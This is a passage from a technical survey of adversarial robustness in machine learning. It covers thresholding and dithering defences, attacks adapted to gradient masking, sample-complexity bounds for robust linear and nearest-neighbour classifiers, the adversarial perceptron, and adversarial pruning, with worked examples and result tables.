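- **Room for the attack.** A black pixel can only get brighter, so binary images leave the adversary fewer permitted changes. For CIFAR-10 the volume of permitted changes shrinks by a factor of about 2^2988 between the original and fully saturated versions. But allowing the attack to go below 0 and above 1 made little difference: robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.
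- **Distance between classes.** Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart. To test this, the researchers reduced the contrast of original and binarized MNIST until the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. The robust accuracies still differed: 90.3% for the smoothed images, 95.5% for the originals and 98.6% for the binarized ones.
- **Network size.** On both datasets, robust accuracy on test images mostly stopped improving beyond a moderate network width.

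Thresholding can explain the results on the binarized images in the first two tests. A black pixel that the attack pushes to −0.3 still rounds to 0. After the contrast reduction, the binarized pixels were about 0.4 from the midpoint, so a threshold at the midpoint could still undo any attack of size 0.3. Ding and colleagues offer no complete explanation.

The training sets also varied in size, from 1,000 images to the full dataset. Robust test accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 images for the MNIST versions but was still rising for the CIFAR-10 versions. Binarized MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 needed different amounts of data, even though every pixel in both is 0 or 1. With binary pixels, robust learning can require about as much data as ordinary learning, but how much ordinary learning requires still depends on the images.

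### Attacks that account for the rounding

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. A network that rounds its input can therefore look robust simply because the attack has no useful gradient to follow.

This has happened with other kinds of preprocessing. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that one early study presented JPEG compression as a very effective defence, and that a later one bypassed it completely with a differentiable version of JPEG. In the 2025 paper's own tests, compression defences that strongly masked gradients were vulnerable to adapted attacks, while two that produced highly realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

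Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the real discretization to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The approximation is an average of all the codewords, weighted toward those nearest the pixel. The discretization figures above come from this stronger attack. The certificate for MNIST doesn't rely on any attack, so hidden gradients can't explain the 96.4% at ε = 0.1.

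The classifiers of Coutinho and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter. One attack altered images to fool a neural network trained to imitate a classifier with one threshold per pixel. Between 4% and 9% of the altered images that fooled the network also fooled the classifier. A direct search on the classifier itself, which moved pixels just across the threshold, succeeded on 62% of images. The difference is partly due to the norm, because the transferred attacks had a sup-norm radius of 0.15 and the search had a Euclidean radius of 3. That Euclidean radius is large enough to move 36 black pixels across a threshold at 0.5. With six thresholds, it is large enough to move 441 black pixels across the lowest one, and the search succeeded on 95% of images.

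Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent test on photographs in *Dithering Defense*. They quantized images before feeding them to DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, which they did not retrain. They tried both plain rounding and Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours so that average colours stay about right. The table gives classification accuracy on the PascalVOC photographs at ε = 3/255. The attack in the last column is designed to survive resizing, rotation and noise.

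| Preprocessing | No attack | Standard gradient attack | Transformation-resistant attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Rounding, 2 levels per channel | 61.9% | 59.5% | 54.7% |
| Rounding, 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 65.7% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering, 8 levels | 93.7% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.9% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
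| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

The trade-off is the same as with codewords. If colour values were spread evenly, a change of 3/255 could move about 5% of them to a different level under plain rounding to 3 levels, and about 45% with 20 levels. Results for the best settings look much better than those of Chen and colleagues on ImageNet, but the attacks in this table did not account for the preprocessing.

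Belousov and colleagues also ran an adapted version of the transformation-resistant attack, which passes gradients through the rounding unchanged. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 69.3% for dithering with 3 levels, and from 79.6% to 77.3% for the same dithering followed by blur. With blur alone, accuracy was still 67.4%, so much of the protection doesn't come from quantization.

The adapted attack also may not have been as strong as possible, so a stronger one might reduce these accuracies further. When it quantized the image at every step, even the undefended network kept 91.6% accuracy. The reported worst case uses better settings, but it still depends on the same rough gradients, and no certificate guarantees it.

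*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) interprets thresholding on MNIST differently, as a way of separating the digit from its background, and applies the idea to photographs by masking out the background. For ordinary networks, this improved accuracy under attack by about 20% on GTSRB but by only 0.7% on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

### Changes that alter the true label

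Thresholding can also make a classifier too stable. Suppose someone turns an image of a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes at a grey level of 0.49. A person sees the 4, but thresholding at 0.5 erases the new strokes, so the classifier still labels the image a 1. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give examples of image pairs that look different to people but are identical after thresholding.

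They also tested how often such changes are possible within the usual attack radius for MNIST. For each digit, they searched for a similar training image of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and size changes. They then moved every pixel of the original towards that image by at most 0.3. In a study with 40 participants, this changed the digit people saw in 21 of 100 images. Almost all the classifiers tested, including one that binarizes its input, kept the original label on all 21.

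An undefended network also got all 21 wrong, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that robustness caused the mistakes. A second test, which changed a median of 25 pixels by any amount, fooled people on 55 images. On those images, the undefended network agreed with the new human labels 54% of the time and the binarizing model 47%, a difference of about four images. A model built to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time.

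The problem comes partly from the definition of robust error, which treats the original label as correct for every permitted change. If a change within ε alters the digit, a classifier that keeps the original label is wrong but scored as correct. A robustness certificate doesn't help, since it only proves that the classifier's answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes changes within the certified radius of MNIST models that made people, but not the models, choose a different label. It argues that more complex image tasks have the same problem, but that it hasn't appeared yet because models for those tasks aren't robust enough.

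One answer is to use a smaller radius. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can only turn black pixels very dark grey, which makes drawing a new digit much harder. The strongest evidence for thresholding on MNIST is at this radius and comes from Schmidt and colleagues' experiment and Chen and colleagues' certificate.

Another solution is to discard less information. A hard threshold at 0.5 ignores changes to black pixels almost five times as large as an attack of 0.1. The two channels of Schmidt and colleagues can ignore changes near black and white while still passing intermediate greys to the rest of the network. Strokes at 0.49 would still reach the rest of the network, but it would have to learn from examples how to interpret them.

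## Two classes that a plane separates, with and without room to spare

Most photographs lack the near-binary pixels that make thresholding work, but their classes might still lie far apart. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied the simplest such case, in which a plane separates the two classes and no attack of radius ε can move a point across it. Some linear classifier therefore makes no standard or robust errors, unlike in the two-Gaussian model, where the classes overlap. How many examples a learner needs to find that classifier depends on whether the plane leaves room to spare beyond ε.

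### Margins before and after the attack

A linear classifier splits the space along a plane (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions). Two classes are linearly separable if some plane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. They are linearly separable at the attack radius ε if some linear classifier has zero robust error, meaning that the entire attack ball around each point lies on the correct side of its plane.

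The margin of two separable classes is the largest Euclidean distance that a separating plane can keep from both. The aspect ratio ρ is the largest Euclidean distance between any two data points, divided by the margin. The maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine, uses the separating plane that stays as far as possible from the training examples. By a classical result, its expected standard error after n examples is at most of order ρ²/n. For a given ρ, this bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates d.

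Replacing every point with its attack ball gives the robust versions of these quantities. The robust margin is the Euclidean distance between a plane and the enlarged classes, and the robust aspect ratio is the diameter of the enlarged data divided by the robust margin.

Suppose the positive class is the single point (2, 0), the negative class is the single point (−2, 0), and the attack can move each point by up to ε in the sup norm. The diameter is 4 and the margin is 2, so the aspect ratio is 2. With ε = 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The robust margin is then 1. The diameter is the distance between opposite outer corners, √40 or about 6.3, so the robust aspect ratio is also about 6.3. As ε approaches 2, the squares approach the vertical line between them, the robust margin shrinks to zero, and the robust aspect ratio grows without limit.

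### Only one plane is robust

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a lower bound on robust error for classes that are separable at exactly the attack radius. For every learning algorithm, some distribution with an aspect ratio below a fixed constant makes the expected robust error at least of order d/n. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier has an expected error of order 1/n on unperturbed inputs. The result holds for attacks measured in the Euclidean norm, the sup norm and most norms in between.

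The construction is easiest to follow for the sup norm. It uses d parallel line segments, one for each coordinate. Segment i starts on the i-th axis, 4.5ε√d from the origin, and runs diagonally, so that every coordinate rises by 4.5ε along it. Inputs are spread evenly over the segments, except for an empty gap in each, across which every coordinate rises by 2ε. Inputs before the gap are negative and inputs after it are positive. The middle of the gap is the segment's switch point, which the learner doesn't know.

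An adversary can push the last negative point up to the switch point and the first positive point down to it. A robust classifier must therefore change its prediction exactly at the switch point of every segment. In d dimensions, d switch points determine a single plane, just as three points do in ordinary space, so only one plane is robust. A plane that only needs to be accurate can cross each segment anywhere between the last negative point and the first positive point, a gap that takes up 4/9 of the segment.

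A training example helps locate only the switch point of its own segment, and only if it lies near the gap. With n examples, each segment gets about n/d of them, and the nearest one on each side lies about d/n of the occupied length from the edge of the gap. If the learner puts the plane halfway between the nearest negative and the nearest positive example on every segment, its robust error is about d/(2n). With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, this is 0.5%. With 1,000 dimensions, reaching the same robust error takes 100,000 examples.

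For Gaussian classes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate the bounds of Dan and colleagues in terms of the lowest errors any classifier can achieve. The gap those bounds give is about the ratio of the lowest robust error to the lowest standard error, so a gap of order d requires an attack that raises the lowest achievable error by a factor of about d. In the argument here, both lowest errors are zero, and the whole difference comes from how hard it is to find the right plane.

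### How small the error must be before the bound applies

The theorem states the bound for every n, but its proof works only for large n, because the switch points can't differ much between segments. If they varied by more than a small multiple of 1/√d of the segment's length, the gap needed for a robust plane would be longer than the segment.

A learner can use this without any data by drawing the plane through the middle of every segment. Suppose the switch points vary evenly within 1/(2√d) of the middle, which keeps the aspect ratio below 9 for sup-norm attacks. The middle plane then has an average robust error of about 0.45/√d, which is 4.5% for d = 100 and 0.45% for d = 10,000. The learner needs examples only to get below this level, and the error follows the d/n rate once n is above roughly d^1.5.

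The switch points in the published construction vary much less, by at most about 1/d³, because the construction has to work for many norms at once. The rate therefore holds only once n reaches order d⁴.

If the target error stays at 1% as the number of dimensions d grows, this family of distributions therefore has no robust sample-complexity gap. A gap of order d appears if the target error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For example, at d = 10,000 and a target of 0.1%, the halfway rule needs about 5 million examples, while the middle plane has zero standard error.

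The proof also covers only learners that return a linear classifier, but for sup-norm attacks the argument extends to all classifiers. If the switch point lies beyond a given point in the stretch of a segment where it might be, some negative inputs can be pushed onto that given point, so the classifier has to label it negative. If the switch point comes earlier, the classifier has to label it positive. The examples don't determine which is the case, so no classifier can be right in both.

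### The adversarial perceptron

When the robust margin is positive, Bhattacharjee and colleagues have an algorithm with an expected robust error of at most order (robust aspect ratio)²/n. It adapts the perceptron, a classical method that goes through the examples one at a time and corrects its weights after each mistake. The adversarial version attacks each example before checking it:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
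2. Take the next example x with label y, and find the permitted alteration z with the lowest score y(w·z). For a sup-norm attack, every coordinate shifts by ε.
3. If the score of z is zero or less, add yz to the weights. Otherwise leave them alone.
4. Continue with the next example.

The following run has two coordinates and a sup-norm attack with ε = 1. At the first step every alteration has a score of zero, so the algorithm can use the unaltered point.

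| Example | Label | Attacked point | Score of attacked point | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | + | (3, 2) | 0 | (3, 2) |
| (2, −2) | + | (1, −3) | −3 | (4, −1) |
| (−2, −3) | − | (−1, −4) | 0 | (5, 3) |
| (−2, 2) | − | (−1, 3) | −4 | (6, 0) |

At the second step, the weights (3, 2) give the unaltered point (2, −2) a score of 6 − 4 = 2, which classifies it correctly. The attack lowers the first coordinate to 1 and the second to −3, and the score drops to 3 − 6 = −3, so the algorithm adds (1, −3) to the weights. After four updates the weights are (6, 0), so the classifier uses only the first coordinate. It classifies all four examples correctly under any attack of radius 1.

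An ordinary perceptron would stop at the weights (3, 2) after the first example, since they classify all four unaltered points correctly. An attack of radius 1 then succeeds on (2, −2) and (−2, 2).

The number of updates has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose the best robust plane passes through the origin. Let u be its unit normal vector, γ the robust margin, and R the largest Euclidean length of any altered point.

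- Every altered point satisfies y(u·z) ≥ γ, so each update raises u·w by at least γ. After t updates, u·w is at least tγ.
- An update happens only when y(w·z) is zero or negative, so it raises the squared length of w by at most R². After t updates, the length of w is at most R√t.

Since u·w can't be larger than the length of w, tγ ≤ R√t, so t ≤ R²/γ². In the example, γ is 1 and the longest altered points, such as (4, 3), have length 5, so no sequence of such points can cause more than 25 updates.

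This limit on updates gives a bound on the error if the algorithm stops after a random number of examples between 0 and n. The chance that the next example causes an update equals the robust error of the current classifier. Over n + 1 examples these chances add up to at most R²/γ², so the expected robust error is at most R²/(γ²(n + 1)). With a limit of 25 updates, 2,499 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%.

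If the best plane doesn't pass through the origin, the algorithm shifts the data so that one example lies at the origin, then gives every input an extra coordinate that the adversary can't change. This increases the bound by only a constant factor.

The approach should carry over to more than two classes. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) gives 2R²/γ² as the classical limit for separable data with several classes, where the margin γ is suitably defined. This limit holds for any sequence of separable points, including points that an adversary has altered.

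### Whether the bound really ignores the dimension

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their upper bound as independent of the dimension d, which doesn't appear in it. This description is fair for Euclidean attacks, because enlarging every point to a Euclidean ball of radius ε adds 2ε to the diameter, however many coordinates there are.

For sup-norm attacks, d can enter through the robust aspect ratio. A sup-norm ball is a cube, and the distance between opposite corners of a cube with sides of 2ε is 2ε√d. Enlarging the points can therefore add up to 2ε√d to the Euclidean diameter D. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 20. The attack can also use up to ε√d of the ordinary margin γ, so

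robust aspect ratio ≤ (D + 2ε√d) / (γ − ε√d)

as long as ε√d is smaller than γ. If ε√d is at most half the ordinary margin, the right-hand side is at most 2ρ + 2. A constant aspect ratio then guarantees a constant robust aspect ratio, and the dimension really does drop out.

The enlarged data contain at least one full cube, so their diameter is at least 2ε√d. The robust aspect ratio can therefore stay bounded only if the robust margin grows at least in proportion to ε√d. At a fixed ε, the Euclidean distance between the classes must also grow like √d.

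Suppose the two classes are the points θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. They are 2√d apart, and at ε = 0.5 the robust margin is √d/2. The enlarged data have a diameter of 3√d, so the robust aspect ratio is 6 for every d.

It fails if the classes differ in only one coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and all other coordinates are zero. The ordinary aspect ratio is 2. At ε = 0.5 the classes are still well separated, since they remain separable at any radius below 1. But with d = 10,000 the enlarged data have a diameter of about 100, while the robust margin is 0.5. The robust aspect ratio is therefore about 200, and its square is about 40,000, or 4d.

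Room to spare in the sup norm isn't enough to make the bound independent of d. If a plane with weights w still separates the classes under sup-norm perturbations of radius ε + g, its robust margin at radius ε is at least g‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is g when all the weight is on one coordinate and g√d when it is spread evenly over all d.

Learning can still be fast when the robust aspect ratio is large. In the one-coordinate example, the adversarial perceptron finds a perfectly robust classifier after one update if it uses the unaltered point at the first step.

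The segments from the lower bound show how much difference a little room makes. If every switch point is in the middle of its segment and ε₀ is the radius at which the classes are exactly separable, then the ordinary margin is ε₀√d, and an attack of radius ε₀ reduces it to zero. The table gives an upper limit on the robust aspect ratio for weaker attacks on the same data.

| Attack radius | Robust aspect ratio, at most | Its square |
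|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.8 | 61 |
| 50% of ε₀ | 17.6 | 309 |
| 90% of ε₀ | 96 | 9,200 |
| 99% of ε₀ | 977 | 955,000 |
| 100% of ε₀ | no limit | no limit |

None of these numbers depends on d. At half the radius, the guarantee for robust learning is about five times worse than the one for ordinary learning. Close to ε₀, the bound is still independent of d but too large to be of much use. For example, at d = 10,000 and 99% of ε₀, a general guarantee of order d/n is much better.

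### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

The general guarantee depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Lines in a plane can label three points in all eight ways if the points aren't on a common line, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is d + 1.

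*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) extended the definition to attacks. The extended definition counts the patterns of robust errors that a family of classifiers can make on a set of labelled points, instead of counting labellings. For linear classifiers, the result is again d + 1 under sup-norm, Euclidean and many other attacks.

The proof uses the distance from each point to the plane, measured in the norm of the attack and counted as negative when the point is on the wrong side. With suitably scaled weights, this distance is a linear function of the weights and the offset, which are d + 1 numbers in total. The lists of distances for n fixed points therefore all lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. The classifier is right on a point if the distance is above zero, or above ε when there is an attack. Subtracting ε from every distance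 shifts the space but doesn't add dimensions. When n is larger than d + 1, the shifted space still misses at least one combination of signs, so the family can't produce every pattern of errors.

Other families can become much more complex under attack. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers on a grid of whole-number points, where each classifier labels one point positive and all others negative. Their VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points positive. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1, a classifier fails on a negative input when its positive point is within reach. For the two inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the positive point (0, 0) is within reach of both, (0, 1) only of the first, (1, 0) only of the second, and (1, 1) of neither, so all four error patterns occur. The same construction in d dimensions gives all 2^d patterns on d inputs, so the VC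 dimension under attack is at least d.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that every family with a finite VC dimension can be robustly learned if the learner may return a classifier from outside the family. Their negative result for learners that must choose from within the family uses classifiers that are each wrong at a few points inside the attack balls of certain inputs. Any one of these classifiers can have a large robust error, but no two are wrong at the same point, so a majority vote of three is right everywhere.

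Their general bound on the number of examples is proportional to the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the family whose answers show every possible combination as the point varies. It can be almost 2^(v+1) when the VC dimension is v, so the bound could be exponential in v. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. For linear classifiers, however, the dual VC dimension is only of order d, so even the 2019 bound was about d².

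In August 2026, Montasser removed the extra factor with bagging, which takes a majority vote of classifiers trained on random resamples of the data. Each resample is drawn from an initial portion of the training set, ranging from a quarter of it to nearly all of it, and each classifier makes no errors on its resample, even under attack. The robust error of the vote is of order v/n, where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples.

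The proof compares the classifiers at one altered input at a time. Suppose the adversary fixes one alteration for every possible input before the learner draws any training data. Against these fixed alterations, a robustly trained classifier is an ordinary classifier that fits its examples, so VC theory limits its average error to about v/n. For each input, the adversary may choose the alteration that fools the largest share of all the classifiers that training could produce. This choice doesn't depend on which training set is drawn, so the limit still applies. For most inputs, even the best alteration therefore fools only a small minority of the voters, though each voter may be fooled by a different alteration.

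The vote must include enough classifiers to be reliable at every point at once, and this number depends on the dual VC dimension. Montasser shows that a family with a VC dimension of 10 can require 2,047 calls to the training routine. With fewer calls, there is some distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 20% at least a third of the time, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three trained classifiers is enough to reach the best possible rate.

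Cullina and colleagues showed that a single linear classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set is enough, without a vote among several, and that the number of examples needed is proportional to d, up to a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri's September 2026 theorem also covers families in which no classifier is perfectly robust.

### Where a gap can appear

As with the Gaussian classes, these guarantees don't contradict the lower bound, because ordinary learning can also take on the order of d examples. For example, each of the d axes can have one point at distance R from the origin, with an arbitrary label. One point's label doesn't help predict the others, so the learner has to see most of them. With equally many points in each class, the margin is only R/√d and the diameter is R√2. The aspect ratio is then √(2d), and the bound for the maximum-margin classifier becomes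 2d/n. The worst case for robust learning is also of order d/n, so it can't be much slower.

The distributions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a constant aspect ratio, so ordinary learning is faster than its worst case by a factor of about d, while robust learning still depends on finding d separate switch points. The result of Cullina and colleagues implies that some distribution is hard to learn robustly. But that distribution may have a tiny margin and be just as hard to learn without an attack, so the result doesn't give an example of a gap between ordinary and robust learning.

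If some linear classifier is perfectly robust, of order d examples are always enough to reach a fixed robust error, which limits the gap between robust and ordinary learning. If ordinary learning on a distribution takes a tenth of its worst-case number of examples, robust learning needs at most about ten times as many, apart from constants. A gap of order d is possible only when ordinary learning needs very few examples.

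However, easy ordinary learning doesn't always come with a gap. On the segments with their switch points in the middle, ordinary learning is equally easy at every attack radius, and at radius ε₀/2 the number of examples the adversarial perceptron needs doesn't grow with d.

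## Separated classes of any shape: nearest neighbours and kernels

Two classes can lie far apart even though no plane separates them, for example when one class forms a ring around the other. A learner can still classify a new input by looking at the training examples near it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, asked which methods of this kind become robust as the training set grows. Some never do, even on well-separated classes where their error on unperturbed inputs goes to zero.

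### Methods that average nearby labels

All the methods in this section give each training example x_i a weight w_i(x) that depends on where the input x is. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and don't depend on the labels. With labels y_i = ±1, the prediction is the sign of the weighted sum of the labels. The methods differ only in how they set the weights:

- A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives weight 1/k to each of the k training points closest to x. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest one.
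- A kernel classifier gives each training point a weight proportional to K(distance/h). K is a decreasing function such as the Gaussian K(u) = exp(−u²), and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall off.
- A histogram classifier cuts the space into cubes and keeps splitting any cube that contains more than a set number of training points. It then takes a majority vote within the cube that contains x. If that cube is empty, it predicts a default label.

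### A condition for robustness in the limit

A method is consistent if, as the number of examples n grows, its standard error approaches the lowest that any classifier can achieve. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend this to robust error. They call a method r-consistent if, at every attack radius ε below r, its robust error eventually gets as low as the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve at radius r. If the classes are more than 2r apart, that lowest error is zero.

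The definition requires ε to be less than r because a learner can't locate a boundary from a finite sample if there is no margin for error in its position. The same problem arises with linear separation at exactly the attack radius.

Their main theorem gives a condition on the weights that guarantees r-consistency on r-separated classes. Take a random test input X and let an adversary move it to any point x′ within distance a. At x′, add up the weights of all training points farther away than b, where b is larger than a. The adversary picks the x′ that makes this sum largest. The expected value of the result must go to zero as n grows, for every choice of a and b:

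E [ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ a of Σ w_i(x′) over all i with ‖x_i − x′‖ > b ] → 0.

Stone's 1977 consistency theorem has a similar condition, but only at X itself. On r-separated classes, this weaker condition is enough for the standard error to go to zero. Robustness requires the condition to hold over the whole ball around X at once.

Setting a = ε and b = r shows why the condition works. Training points of the other class are at least 2r from X, and so at least 2r − ε from x′, which is more than r. If the points farther than r have less than half of the total weight, the classifier predicts the correct class at every x′ the adversary can reach. The chance that they have half or more is at most twice the expected value above, so the robust error goes to zero when that expected value does.

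**Nearest neighbours** meet the condition if k/n tends to zero, which includes k = 1. A finite number of balls, each with positive probability and diameter less than b − a, can cover almost all of the distribution. With enough data, every ball contains more than k training points. If X is in one of the balls, an adversary who moves it by at most a leaves it less than b from all the training points in that ball. Its k nearest neighbours are therefore all closer than b, and the weight beyond b is zero.

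Kernels meet the condition if h goes to zero and, for every c above 1, K(cu)/K(u) goes to zero as u grows. The Gaussian kernel decays this fast, but inverse powers don't.

For example, suppose 10% of inputs are at the point 0 on a line and belong to class A, while 90% are at 2.5 and belong to class B. An adversary with ε = 1 can move an A input to 1, which is 1 away from the A examples and 1.5 away from the B examples. With the Gaussian kernel and h = 0.1, each A example then has about e^125 times the weight of each B example, so the prediction is still A. With K(u) = 1/(1 + u²), the ratio is about 2.2, and there are nine times as many B examples, so the prediction is B. A smaller h doesn't help, because the ratio never exceeds 2.25. With this kernel, the classifier makes no errors without an attack, but its robust error is 10% with any amount of data.

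In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) saw the same difference on artificial data made of circles, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. With an exponential kernel, robust accuracy approached 80%, the best possible. With a polynomial kernel, standard accuracy converged, but robust accuracy did not and was lower for larger attacks.

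### Why histograms fail

The 2020 paper's counterexample for histograms is one-dimensional. Positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 and negative inputs between 0.5 and 1, with both classes equally common. The classes are 0.25 apart, so they are r-separated for r = 0.1.

The histogram starts with one cell from 0 to 1 and keeps halving it. The resulting cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives a training point, so it keeps the default negative label. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can push any positive input above 0.15 into this cell. Such inputs make up 40% of the positive class and 20% of all inputs. Robust accuracy therefore stays at 0.8 however many training examples there are, while standard accuracy goes to 1.

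Making the default label positive moves the problem to the negative class. The adversary can then push negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 into the empty cell, and robust accuracy is 0.9.

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier works well on this distribution. It puts the boundary halfway between the largest positive example and the smallest negative one. Any boundary between 0.35 and 0.4 withstands an attack of 0.1, and with 50 examples from each class, the halfway point falls in this range more than 99% of the time.

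Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also compared the two methods on half-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. Under sup-norm attacks of radius 0.1, the robust accuracy of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier approached 1 as the training set grew, while the histogram's approached 0.5. More data can make a histogram less robust, probably because the cells shrink and more empty cells fall within the adversary's reach.

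They conclude that, for methods like these, adversarial examples come mostly from the training algorithm. This is convincing for unlimited data, since one algorithm succeeds and another fails on the same separated classes. With a realistic number of examples, even the right algorithm can fail for lack of data.

The theorem holds for any distance, provided the separation, the attack and the method all use the same one. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives an example in which each class lies on a sphere, with one sphere inside the other. Suppose the radii are 1 and 3. A sphere of radius 2 between them is at a Euclidean distance of 1 from both classes. But in 10,000 dimensions, the surface that is equally far from both classes in the sup norm comes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.03 of the inner sphere. A nearest-neighbour classifier that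 uses the sup norm would therefore be vulnerable to tiny Euclidean attacks, even with unlimited data.

### Adversarial pruning for classes that overlap

When classes overlap, a few examples of one class lie among examples of the other, and a one-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a small region around each of them to the wrong class for that area. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that for any fixed k, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever both labels are possible. Suppose 10% of the labels in some region are negative. Then at least one of the 50 training points closest to an input there is negative with a probability of 99.5%, and those 50 points get closer to the input as the training set grows. The standard error of one nearest neighbour is affected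 much less, approaching 18% in such a region, compared with the lowest possible 10%.

One solution is to use more neighbours. Wang and colleagues show that k of order √(dn log n) is enough to approach the robustness of the most accurate classifier. For a million examples in 10 dimensions, k is on the order of 12,000. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later showed that, for a closely related goal, k only has to grow faster than log n, and that slower growth fails even for a simple distribution on a line.

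However, the most accurate classifier may not be robust. For example, if the more likely label alternates in stripes narrower than the attack radius, the most accurate classifier follows the stripes, so an adversary can change its answer on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is correct about half the time, with or without an attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, instead aim directly for the lowest robust error. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes the fewest training examples needed to leave examples of different classes at least 2r apart. It then trains any classifier on the remaining examples.

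For example, let r = 0.5, with positive examples at 0, 0.3 and 2.2 on a line and negative ones at 1.9, 2.5 and 3. The positive example at 2.2 is less than 2r = 1 away from all three negative ones, and no other pair of opposite-class examples is that close. Pruning removes only the example at 2.2. Before pruning, an adversary could move a negative input from 2.0 to just past 2.05, and the one-nearest-neighbour classifier would label it positive. After pruning, the classifier's only boundary is at 1.1.

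To separate the classes, Yang and colleagues remove at least one example from every pair of differently labelled examples that are too close, and try to remove as few as possible. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm efficiently finds the smallest set to remove. With three or more, finding it is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method still separates the classes and removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

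No classifier can withstand attacks of radius r on both of two differently labelled examples that are less than 2r apart, so the share of examples that remain after pruning is the highest possible robust accuracy on the training set. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by nearest neighbours, or by a kernel that decays fast enough, is r-consistent for every distribution, including those with overlapping classes.

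### Pruning on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets. They scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced each image to 25 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They measured robustness as the average sup-norm distance from 100 correctly classified test inputs to their nearest adversarial examples. For one nearest neighbour, they could compute it exactly. The table shows results for six of the datasets before and after pruning with r = 0.3.

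| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy without attack | Average distance to adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 2,000 → 1,144 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 → 11,128 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 12,000 → 10,477 | 100% → 98.0% | 0.075 → 0.089 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 12,000 → 7,348 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
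| Cancer | 483 → 473 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 0.137 → 0.193 |
| Diabetes | 568 → 379 | 69.5% → 66.0% | 0.035 → 0.164 |

Pruning increased the distance on all nine datasets, by factors between 1.2 and 4.7. Adversarial training, which here meant adding attacked copies of the training examples, reduced it on eight. For decision trees, pruning did better than a specialised defence on six datasets and worse on three.

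The largest factors are misleading, though. On the diabetes data, pruning with r = 0.5 leaves 370 examples. Differently labelled examples must then be 1 apart, the largest distance the scaled features allow, so little more than one class can remain. Pruning with r = 0.3 leaves only nine more examples, so the classifier probably gives the same answer almost everywhere. It is hard to attack but not very useful, and it scores well because the average includes only inputs it classifies correctly.

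On MNIST, the distance grew by a factor of only 1.4, but accuracy fell by just one percentage point. The results also depend on r. On the half-moons, r = 0.1 raised the distance to 0.151 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. With r = 0.3, just 57% of the half-moon examples remain, so no classifier can withstand attacks of that size on more than 57% of the training set.

### How many examples nearest neighbours need

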